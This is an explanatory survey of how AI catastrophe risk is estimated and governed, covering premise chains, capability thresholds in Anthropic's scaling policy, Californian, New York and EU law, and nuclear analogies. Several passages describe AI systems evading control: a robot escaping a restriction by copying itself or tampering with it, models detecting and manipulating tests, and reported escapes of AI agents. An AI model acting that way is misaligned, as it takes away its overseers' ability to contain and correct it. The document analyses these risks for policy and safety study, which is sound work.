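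The separate figures are more useful for finding where people disagree. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters about the same premises, and Carlsmith discussed their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The superforecasters gave the first three premises probabilities of 80%, 90% and 58%, all higher than Carlsmith's, and the last three 25%, 5% and 40%, all much lower. So they expected alignment to be harder but thought people would contain the damage. Carlsmith's views changed only somewhat in response, and Carlsmith was especially reluctant to defer to them on the last premise, which is largely a question of ethics.

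### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. Their article in the journal *Philosophy of AI* examines an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They then describe four "survival stories" in which one of the premises is false:

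- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If t, c, a and o are their chances of success, each given the failure of the stories before it, then

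P(doom) = (1 − t)(1 − c)(1 − a)(1 − o)

The article works this out for several imaginary people.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
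| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each story and by a factor of more than 6,500 on the result. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist unreasonable because every story faces a serious obstacle. A ban, for example, needs worldwide agreement among rivals who each want the benefits of AI. Oversight has to work for the few thousand years the article considers, and small risks add up over that time. At a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of disaster within a thousand years would be 63%. Because the article looks thousands of years ahead, its results are not comparable with Carlsmith's estimate for 2070.

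The obstacle to alignment is more controversial. In a published commentary, *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) argues that the article does not substantiate its claim that extremely powerful systems would enter destructive conflict with humanity. If the pessimist agreed and raised the figure for alignment from 10% to 70%, the chance of doom would fall from 66% to 22%.

In another reply, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) argues that the model is incomplete, partly because its definition of existential risk leaves out wellbeing. People might survive and make their own choices, yet lose resources to AI systems and end up with lives so poor that the outcome is as bad as extinction.

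The second gap is that the model assumes "decisive" risks, in which powerful agents cause a sudden disaster. Vredenburgh borrows Kasirzadeh's idea that risk can also accumulate, as many connected AI systems gradually weaken institutions until a shock makes them collapse. Systems of modest ability could do this, so a technical plateau would not guarantee survival. If the moderate optimist thinks doom still has a 10% chance after a technical plateau, that adds 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percentage points, and nearly doubles the total to 11.25%.

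This also affects the advice that follows from the model. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people who put their hopes in a ban should try to use accidents to bring one about, since preventing every accident might remove the pressure for it. Vredenburgh replies that accumulating risk may produce no useful accident before it is too late. Before the financial crisis, for example, banks ran down their reserves for decades, but they could cover small shortfalls by borrowing from each other, so nothing prompted stricter rules. Another objection is moral, since a regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of an accident would be using the accident's victims as a means to protect others.

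### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that long chains of stages tend to make an event look less likely than it is. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

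Yudkowsky blames three errors. People don't revise their picture of the world enough when they suppose that the earlier stages have come true. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so each extra stage lowers the combined probability, and ten stages at 80% each give only 11%.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the first error can matter. Suppose AI systems are either hard to control or easy to control, with equal probability. Three premises each independently have a 90% chance of being true in the hard case and a 10% chance in the easy case. Averaged over the two cases, each premise has a 50% chance, and multiplying those averages gives 12.5%. The correct probability that all three are true is 36.5%, because if the first premise is true, control is probably hard, and then the other two are probably true too.

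Silver's forecast is weak evidence that the errors are common, since Yudkowsky picked it after Trump had done unexpectedly well. Commenters on the post objected that splitting a question into stages is not itself a mistake, and one recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project routinely did this.

The superforecasters' answers on AI are a slightly better test. Their median estimates for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall estimate for all six being true was 1%. The gap is in the direction Yudkowsky would expect, but it could also arise without anyone making a mistake, because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products.

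Carlsmith anticipated the objection and also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. But Carlsmith deliberately kept the versions consistent, so their agreement shows little.

The argument resumed over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* and put the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%:

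0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

The factors are the chances that people build superintelligent agents, that ordinary training fails to align them, that better methods also fail, that no near miss leads people to shut them down, and that the agents can then defeat humanity. Bentham's Bulldog knew of the multiple-stage fallacy and replied that each figure was conditional on the earlier ones. According to the review, people also make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply at all.

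Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, objected to judging each step by a general sense that such steps are uncertain, and showed how the same habit can produce a high estimate. If humanity has to survive superintelligence every year for a century, and someone gives each year a modest-sounding 99% chance of survival, the chance of destruction over the century is 63%.

### Routes outside the chain

Even an accurate estimate of a chain of premises covers only catastrophes in which every premise holds. Carlsmith calls the 5% a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that does not fit all six premises. The estimate also excludes catastrophes that people deliberately use AI to cause. Bentham's Bulldog gives about 8% to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in ways outside the chain, which is more than the blogger's estimate for the chain itself. Harms mentions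 misuse, gradual disempowerment and routes nobody has thought of.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the division as a formula. If E is an existential outcome and C is a specified catastrophe caused through AI, then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

The second term includes outcomes such as a slow, permanent loss of human control without any single catastrophe. Reporting only the first term as "the risk from AI" in effect treats the second as zero.

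A long list of possible routes to disaster can make disaster look too likely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes this as the reverse of the error Yudkowsky named. If ten independent routes each have a 5% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. If all ten depend on the same underlying failure and happen together or not at all, the chance is still 5%. Engineers use fault trees and Bayesian networks to keep track of alternatives and shared causes.

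### Structure and numbers

Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which premises a model should use and how they should connect. Estimating each premise's probability more carefully does not reduce it.

In *Eli's review of Is power seeking AI an existential risk*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objected that Carlsmith's premises are about avoiding a catastrophe, when the task is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and that this may bias readers towards low estimates. If a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with an 80% chance, the risk is 33%. If preventing one requires five things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the risk is 67%. Someone who feels about 80% sure of each step could arrive at either figure, depending on which list they were given.

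How to treat timing is another structural choice. Carlsmith's premises share a deadline but do not include the chance that a lasting solution to alignment comes before a catastrophe. If that chance were 30%, and the original estimates had not allowed for it, a risk of 10% would fall to 7%.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turned the six premises into an interactive model. The median estimate from Carlsmith's expert reviewers was 9.15%, and a curve fitted to their answers implied that about a tenth of experts would put the risk above 17%. The curve captures disagreement about how probable the premises are. However, a few reviewers were reluctant to accept the premises as the right way to divide the problem, and the model has no result for them.

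Users can also weigh the chain against broader arguments, such as the comparison with a more intelligent species. In an invented example where the chain gives a 5% probability of catastrophe and the species argument gives 50%, the simple average is 27.5%. Giving the chain three times the weight lowers the average to about 16%. The choice of weight depends on how much the user trusts each kind of reasoning, and evidence about the six premises cannot determine it.

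Jackson and colleagues found few methods for assigning probabilities to AI catastrophe scenarios or comparing their importance. This makes the results hard to use for setting risk limits or choosing between policies. If a rule were set to take effect at, say, a 5% risk, whether it did so would depend heavily on who drew up the list of premises.

### What a formal model would need

A mathematical model might replace some of these personal judgements with proofs. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what such a model would have to contain. They consider the hypothesis that almost any goal, if an AI system pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, but take no position on whether it is true. They call this hypothesis the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", after the economic principle that a measure stops being a good one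 once people make it a target.

They explain their method with an example in which Alice says her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss because it is pointing at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model can be inaccurate in many ways and still help settle this disagreement, but it must include the Moon's motion.

The argument about AI has four parts, mostly familiar from the agent model: an imperfectly specified goal, a motive to take the world apart for resources, human extinction as a result, and the failure of any restriction on a powerful enough agent. The paper illustrates the last part with a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot might persuade someone to act for it, build a second robot, rub out the chalk, or do something its makers never thought of.

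| What the model must include | Example that lacks it |
|---|---|
| Human concerns such as "harm" that are not basic building blocks of the model | A world where the agent's only two actions are "help" and "harm" |
| An agent able to alter or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference venue full of inert objects |
| An outcome that stands for human extinction | A boat-racing game where the worst result is a crash |
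| At least one way around restrictions: acting through others, making copies, tampering with the restriction or exploiting something the designer did not know | A model of the Earth built in the game Minecraft |

Kovarik and colleagues add two general conditions. A model's designers must have tried to represent reality with some accuracy, and an outstanding team of experts must be able to find the agent's near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal. The second condition conflicts with the others because each feature in the table makes a model harder to analyse, so a model that has them all may be too complex for proofs. Experts can solve some versions of poker, but poker doesn't include humans who could be wiped out or a world that could be dismantled. The real world meets every other condition, but nobody can solve it.

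Experiments are an alternative, but the most informative ones might require building the dangerous systems. The paper concludes that extinction from AI could be "invisible" to current scientific methods whether or not the danger is real. If so, the lack of a rigorous demonstration of the danger would be poor evidence against it and no evidence for it.

The conclusion is tentative, because Kovarik and colleagues do not prove that a suitable model must be unmanageable, and they examine only one argument for extinction. The hypothesis also assumes unlimited power to optimise, which real systems may never have. A model too complex for proofs could still be useful for experiments, and researchers might be able to split the question into independent parts and study each with a simpler model. They would first need to show that the parts are independent, since a shared cause could distort the combined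 answer, as it did in the example with three premises.

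## Dangerous-capability thresholds in company policies and law

Companies and legislators have had to write rules for advanced AI without an agreed probability of catastrophe, and most use a model of risk that does not need one. A developer lists the abilities that would make an AI system dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. It tests new systems for those abilities and strengthens its safeguards once a system reaches a set level, called a capability threshold. The model usually covers one developer and its systems, and it treats what a system can do as the source of the danger.

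### Biosafety levels and the Seoul commitments

Laboratories that handle microbes have long worked in a similar way. American guidelines set out four biosafety levels, each requiring stricter containment than the one below. Level 1 is for organisms that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and level 4 is for deadly ones such as the Ebola virus. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, loosely copied this scheme in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023.

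*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) examined that version. AI Safety Level 1 covered narrow systems such as chess programs. Level 2 covered the general-purpose models of the time, which might give unreliable information about bioweapons. A model reached level 3 if it substantially increased the risk from such weapons or showed a low-level ability to copy itself and operate on its own. Anthropic left the details of level 4 and above for later.

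Unlike the biosafety scale, which ends at level 4, Anthropic's scale had no highest level. Kasirzadeh warns that an open-ended scale can give the false impression that safeguards will always keep up with capabilities. A laboratory also usually knows which organism it will handle, whereas an AI developer has to train a model before finding out what it can do. The model may also gain abilities later, when users connect it to new tools.

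At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers made voluntary promises to publish frameworks of this kind. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic in adopting a framework. They credit the frameworks with laying a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

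### Anthropic's framework, from test to decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current in early December. It has four thresholds.

| Threshold | What would cross it | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Keep or improve its present protections, such as filters on requests and measures against theft of the model |
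| New types of chemical or biological weapon | The ability to replace a scarce world-leading specialist on a well-funded weapons team | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on early detection |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that sabotage could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the systems' abilities and behaviour, on monitoring and on the level of risk |
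| Automated research and development (R&D) | The ability to replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, assess alignment systematically and improve its own testing of safeguards |

The fourth threshold became the important one in 2026. Anthropic defines a doubling of the pace of progress as two years' normal progress in one year. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, so a doubled pace means a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' normal improvement in one year.

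Researchers must speed up even more than that. Ajeya Cotra of METR uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so tripling the pace of discovery with the same computing power takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) puts the current speed-up at perhaps tenfold, because new ideas become harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold. Both figures are rough, but they show why Anthropic does not count a doubling of researchers' productivity as crossing the threshold.

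In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in a private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

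On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on its observations of current ones. The day before, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerned the pace of progress across models rather than a single model. The policy allows a decision based on expectations because a speed-up can be measured only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders cannot check such a decision without the forecasts, which Anthropic has not published.

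Under the policy, company specialists draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' systems pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. Once a model has crossed the automated R&D threshold, an outside reviewer must read a nearly complete version of any report if its public version leaves out important evidence.

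Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to the measures in the table but does not by itself stop development. The company had already achieved one related goal. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, by October its own testers could find ways around its filters for biological weapons at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic lists tougher measures, such as security that could withstand the most capable governments, only as recommendations for the whole industry. It promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at this level have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own match theirs.

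### Catastrophe as the law defines it

A company can revise its own framework whenever it likes, but a law has to fix its terms in words. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The state leaves the choice of thresholds to the companies but defines the catastrophe. The law covers foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will materially contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must be "arising from a single incident", and the model must do at least one of these things in that incident:

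- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some very large harms. If a model helped a hundred poisoners each kill ten people in separate attacks, a thousand people would die without any single incident reaching the limit. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals and killed 200 people might also fall outside the definition if a human directed the model throughout.

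The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set different limits of at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. The harm did not have to come from a single incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law.

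The EU's code of practice details the AI Act's duties for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. It covers "systemic risk", which the act defines as large-scale risk from those models' capabilities. The code lists four such risks: weapons of the kinds on California's list, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A risk does not have to involve a minimum number of deaths to count. Developers must set their own capability-based risk tiers and model how each risk could lead to harm. However, Jackson and colleagues note that the code does not specify the methods, so two companies could model the same risk very differently.

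Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, whether or not they had harmed anyone. The magazine Reason objected in November that this would criminalise AI that already exists.

| Text | Example inside the definition | Example outside it |
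|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A model gives expert help to someone who releases a pathogen that kills 60 people | A hundred separate attacks that each kill ten people |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | A model acting alone commits a series of crimes that together kill 120 people | The pathogen release that kills 60 people, if it causes no other serious injuries and little damage |
| EU code of practice | An advanced model manipulates voters on a large scale without killing anyone | Widespread harm from many simple chatbots |
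| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A system with a listed trait that has never caused harm | An attack using a system with none of the listed traits |

Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It doesn't adopt any legal definition, and the company deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. An attack that killed 60 people could therefore be a catastrophe under Californian law without being one under the policy. SB 53 also covers radiological and nuclear risks and cyber operations. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed references to all three from its policy in February 2026 without explaining why.

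### Why thresholds are attractive

The forecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration still disagreed widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly. They could nonetheless have agreed to test whether a particular model helps a biology student make a weapon, and developers can run such a test before release.

A threshold also lets a company decide on its response before it has a finished product to sell. A public commitment makes it more embarrassing to back down later. Williams and Freund add that pausing because it had reached a threshold would be a credible signal that a company thought the danger was serious, and might prompt governments to act.

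Regulators can check whether a company published a framework, ran the tests it described and installed the safeguards. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Checking compliance is much easier than judging whether a company's estimate of the chance of extinction is reasonable, but it is also more limited, because a company can fully comply with a weak framework.

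### Capability is a source of risk

A capability threshold is defined by what a system can do, but the risk also depends on who uses the system, what they want and what obstacles they face. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one user in a million would attempt an attack, and that an attempt without AI has a 1% chance of success. Model A raises that chance to 10%, which crosses the threshold, but only 500 vetted scientists can use it. Model B raises it to 4%, which does not cross the threshold, but 50 million people use it. Model A adds 0.0005 × 0.09 expected successful attacks, or less than 0.0001, while model B adds 50 × 0.03 = 1.5, so a regulator looking only at the threshold would focus on the model that adds less risk.

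Defenders of thresholds can reply that crossing one is supposed to start an assessment of risk. The safeguards that follow, such as vetting users, are meant to reduce exposure to the capability. METR also distinguished capability from risk in its review of Anthropic, finding a low risk from models that might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's Risk Reports are also meant to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. This reply is weaker for models just below a threshold, because they may never get such a detailed assessment.

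Kasirzadeh objects that the numbers used to define a catastrophe lack a rigorous justification. The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. A company that wanted lighter rules would have reason to argue for higher figures. The 2023 policy also counted only harm that a model directly caused, which left out contributions such as starting an arms race. California's law uses the looser phrase "materially contribute", but its list of things the model must do still excludes most indirect routes to harm.

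### Tests as imperfect proxies

Developers cannot test whether a model would help carry out a real attack, so they use substitutes such as written questions, simulated tasks and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Red-teaming can show that a safeguard fails, but a safeguard that passes may still fail against real attackers, who may be more skilled and imaginative than the testers.

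Tests also become uninformative when models get too good at them. In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate the work of its entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model did not cross this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were still getting harder to measure.

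Anthropic's policy also acknowledges that models may become able to detect and manipulate tests, which is close to MIRI's objection to relying on trials.

In 2024, Anthropic began to address the weakness of fixed tests by requiring staff to make a positive case that a model was still well short of a threshold, instead of specifying the tests in advance. This lets evaluators use the best evidence available, but it gives up part of the appeal of thresholds, because outsiders can check a test score more easily than a judgement, especially when the evidence is secret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

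### Several models below the line

Most frameworks began by testing one model at a time. Kasirzadeh argues that several models, each below a threshold, could together exceed it. An attacker might ask a powerful, well-guarded model to solve a hard but innocent-looking problem, then ask a weaker model without safeguards to do the openly malicious part. Neither developer would see the whole attack. Tests of single models would also miss risk that accumulates across many systems.

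Simulations of how models interact could help, but Kasirzadeh doubts that their results would apply reliably to the real world and would not use them as the only safeguard. Anthropic's current policy partly addresses the objection. A Risk Report covers all the company's publicly released models, and the automated R&D threshold can depend on the pace of progress across models. But a company cannot test how its models would work with every rival's model, including ones released later. A regulator with access to several companies could do more, unless the law defined the danger one model at a time.

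### Changes to the frameworks in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic eased its commitment to a response agreed in advance. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that language. Under the old rule, which Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* called a "binary trigger", a model that reached a threshold had to be shown to be safe before training could continue.

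Anthropic said it made the change because, if it stopped alone, less careful companies would set the pace of development and it would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. The old rule also gave the company a reason not to admit crossing a threshold, because doing so could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change, but came to prefer it to keeping a promise Anthropic probably would not have honoured. They point out that a footnote in earlier versions already allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more about their risks in return. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

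The November announcement is some evidence for the argument about incentives, because Anthropic relied only on expectations when it declared that it had met a threshold. But this is only one case, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose risks regardless of its safety policy.

Anthropic also changed the threshold as its models improved. Until February, the threshold was the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. Version 3.0 replaced this with compressing two years of AI progress into one, and Anthropic revised the wording again in April and July. Under the July version, a steady pace of progress does not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Each revision may have made the definition more accurate, but changing a threshold as models approach it weakens the protection that comes from setting it in advance.

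Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants laws to do some of what the company says it cannot do alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, and limits on the speed of AI development, partly to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. But on 30 November, the day the essay appeared, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause on general release does not by itself limit a company's internal use of its models, which speeds up its research.

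## Nuclear weapons, arms races and other analogies

Anthropic based its AI safety levels on those used in laboratories that handle microbes, and many other proposals for governing advanced AI also began as comparisons with something familiar. When people draw such an analogy, they map features of a known case onto AI and usually carry over the remedy used in that case.

Some researchers compare AI chips to uranium. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few facilities can produce and inspectors can detect, so governments have limited the spread of weapons by controlling those materials. The most capable AI models need large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, so controlling chips might limit the spread of dangerous AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons from the nuclear field and reports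 two limits to this comparison. Chips are harder to find because they are not radioactive. And once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers set by training, anyone can copy them, which is impossible with uranium. These differences matter because controls on uranium work only if inspectors can find it and thieves cannot multiply it.

### Maas's review of 55 analogies

In *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, grouped them into five categories, and listed the policy questions that each analogy emphasises.

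| What the analogy describes | Example | What it emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | A black box | Opacity, loss of human control, lack of accountability |
| How AI works | A pattern-matcher, or "autocomplete on steroids" | Bias, lack of true understanding, fundamental limits |
| How people relate to it | An animal | Protection from abuse, legal liability for what it does |
| What people use it for | A strategic asset, like nuclear weapons | Races between states, global proliferation |
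| Its side effects | A pollutant of society | Less reliable information online |

Maas uses "analogy" broadly, so the list includes plain descriptions such as "software" and "autonomous system". A single label can also highlight one issue while hiding another. For example, calling AI a black box draws attention to how little people understand it, but may hide the choices its designers made.

Maas describes five stages at which an analogy can affect a technology, beginning with invention. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigners condemned cybernetics as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and scientists there came to treat computers only as tools to think with. The United States later spent $1 billion on a programme to build "machines that think".

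At the next stage, an analogy can attract particular scholars to study a technology's effects, as the comparison between computer code and legal text attracted lawyers. It can also help put an issue on the political agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines succeeded partly by emphasising the injuries these weapons cause, but this approach has helped the campaign against "killer robots" less. When officials then choose among policies, calling AI a "product" points them to product safety law, which may not cover dangers that arise while a company is developing a system.

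The last stage is legislation and the courts, where judges often decide a new case by comparing it with an old one. American law protects online services from liability for what their users post. If a chatbot falsely accused a real person of a crime, a court that compared the chatbot to a search engine might extend some of that protection to the company, while a court that treated the chatbot as the author of its answer could hold the company liable. Maas's cases show that people rely on analogies in such decisions, but experiments are a better way to measure how much the analogies change the outcome.

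### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power stations

Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the comparison with nuclear weapons appears to have "won out" over the others. But people who compare AI to nuclear technology may be thinking of either weapons or power plants. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) mentions a proposal of each kind. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants.

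| | AI as a nuclear weapon | AI as a nuclear power station |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | A hostile state or group obtains it, or rivals use it | The operator makes a mistake or equipment fails |
| Who has to act | Rival governments | The operator and a national regulator |
| Remedies | Treaties, control of materials, deterrence, or a crash programme to get there first | Licences, redundant safeguards, incident reports, liability rules |
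| Success | Few states have it and nobody uses it | Any number of plants run without a serious accident |

The two sets of remedies can conflict. If a company discovers that its models can get around a common safeguard, someone who compares AI to a power station would want to tell every other company so that they can fix the fault, while someone who regards the models as weapons would want to keep the details secret.

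Researchers who use the weapon analogy draw many of their lessons from the 1940s. Hatz describes a study by Toby Ord of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Soviet spies got past its security, and Ord concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they reach very powerful AI, because their rivals would probably be close behind, leaving them little time. Another lesson comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and both wanted to keep other countries from getting them. An AI treaty that locked in one country's lead could face the same objection as the Baruch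 Plan.

Treaties also depend on verification. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons each gave off. Nobody can yet examine an AI model and produce evidence of its dangers that all experts would accept. Fujimoto and Benz still take nuclear arms control as their guide for military AI, because no other field has such a long record of hostile superpowers reaching agreements they could verify. According to one study in Hatz's review, verification could become manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips.

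A broader objection to the nuclear analogy is that AI is a general-purpose technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives this as its main reason for not basing AI policy on the analogy. A country can give up nuclear weapons without affecting its hospitals and factories, but giving up advanced AI would also mean losing medical and industrial benefits, so the country would want much more in return. The objection is weaker against narrow agreements, such as limits on particular military systems.

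American officials have also used the Manhattan Project as a reason to build AI faster. Gibbons cites a 2024 report to Congress that recommended a similar programme for "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The same history can support other policies. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the project's real lessons are about talent and steady research funding.

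Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy and wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers. But Gibbons finds one part of the comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. The harm from a model comes later, though, when other people misuse it. Requiring a second person to approve a release, as some members of Congress want for the first use of nuclear weapons, would not control what users did afterward.

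### Robinson's case for redundant safeguards

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company and argued for the nuclear power station analogy in an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He wants companies to prepare releases with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026) so that an ordinary human mistake doesn't cause a disaster. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* adds that Robinson also pointed to aviation, and blamed that summer's escapes of AI agents on how quickly and flexibly people in the industry work.

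This argument does not depend on whether AI systems have hostile goals. A company could act on it without waiting for a treaty with China, but would have to accept slower releases. Trial and error is an efficient way to improve a product when the errors do little damage, but it is poorly suited to learning about failures that could kill many people.

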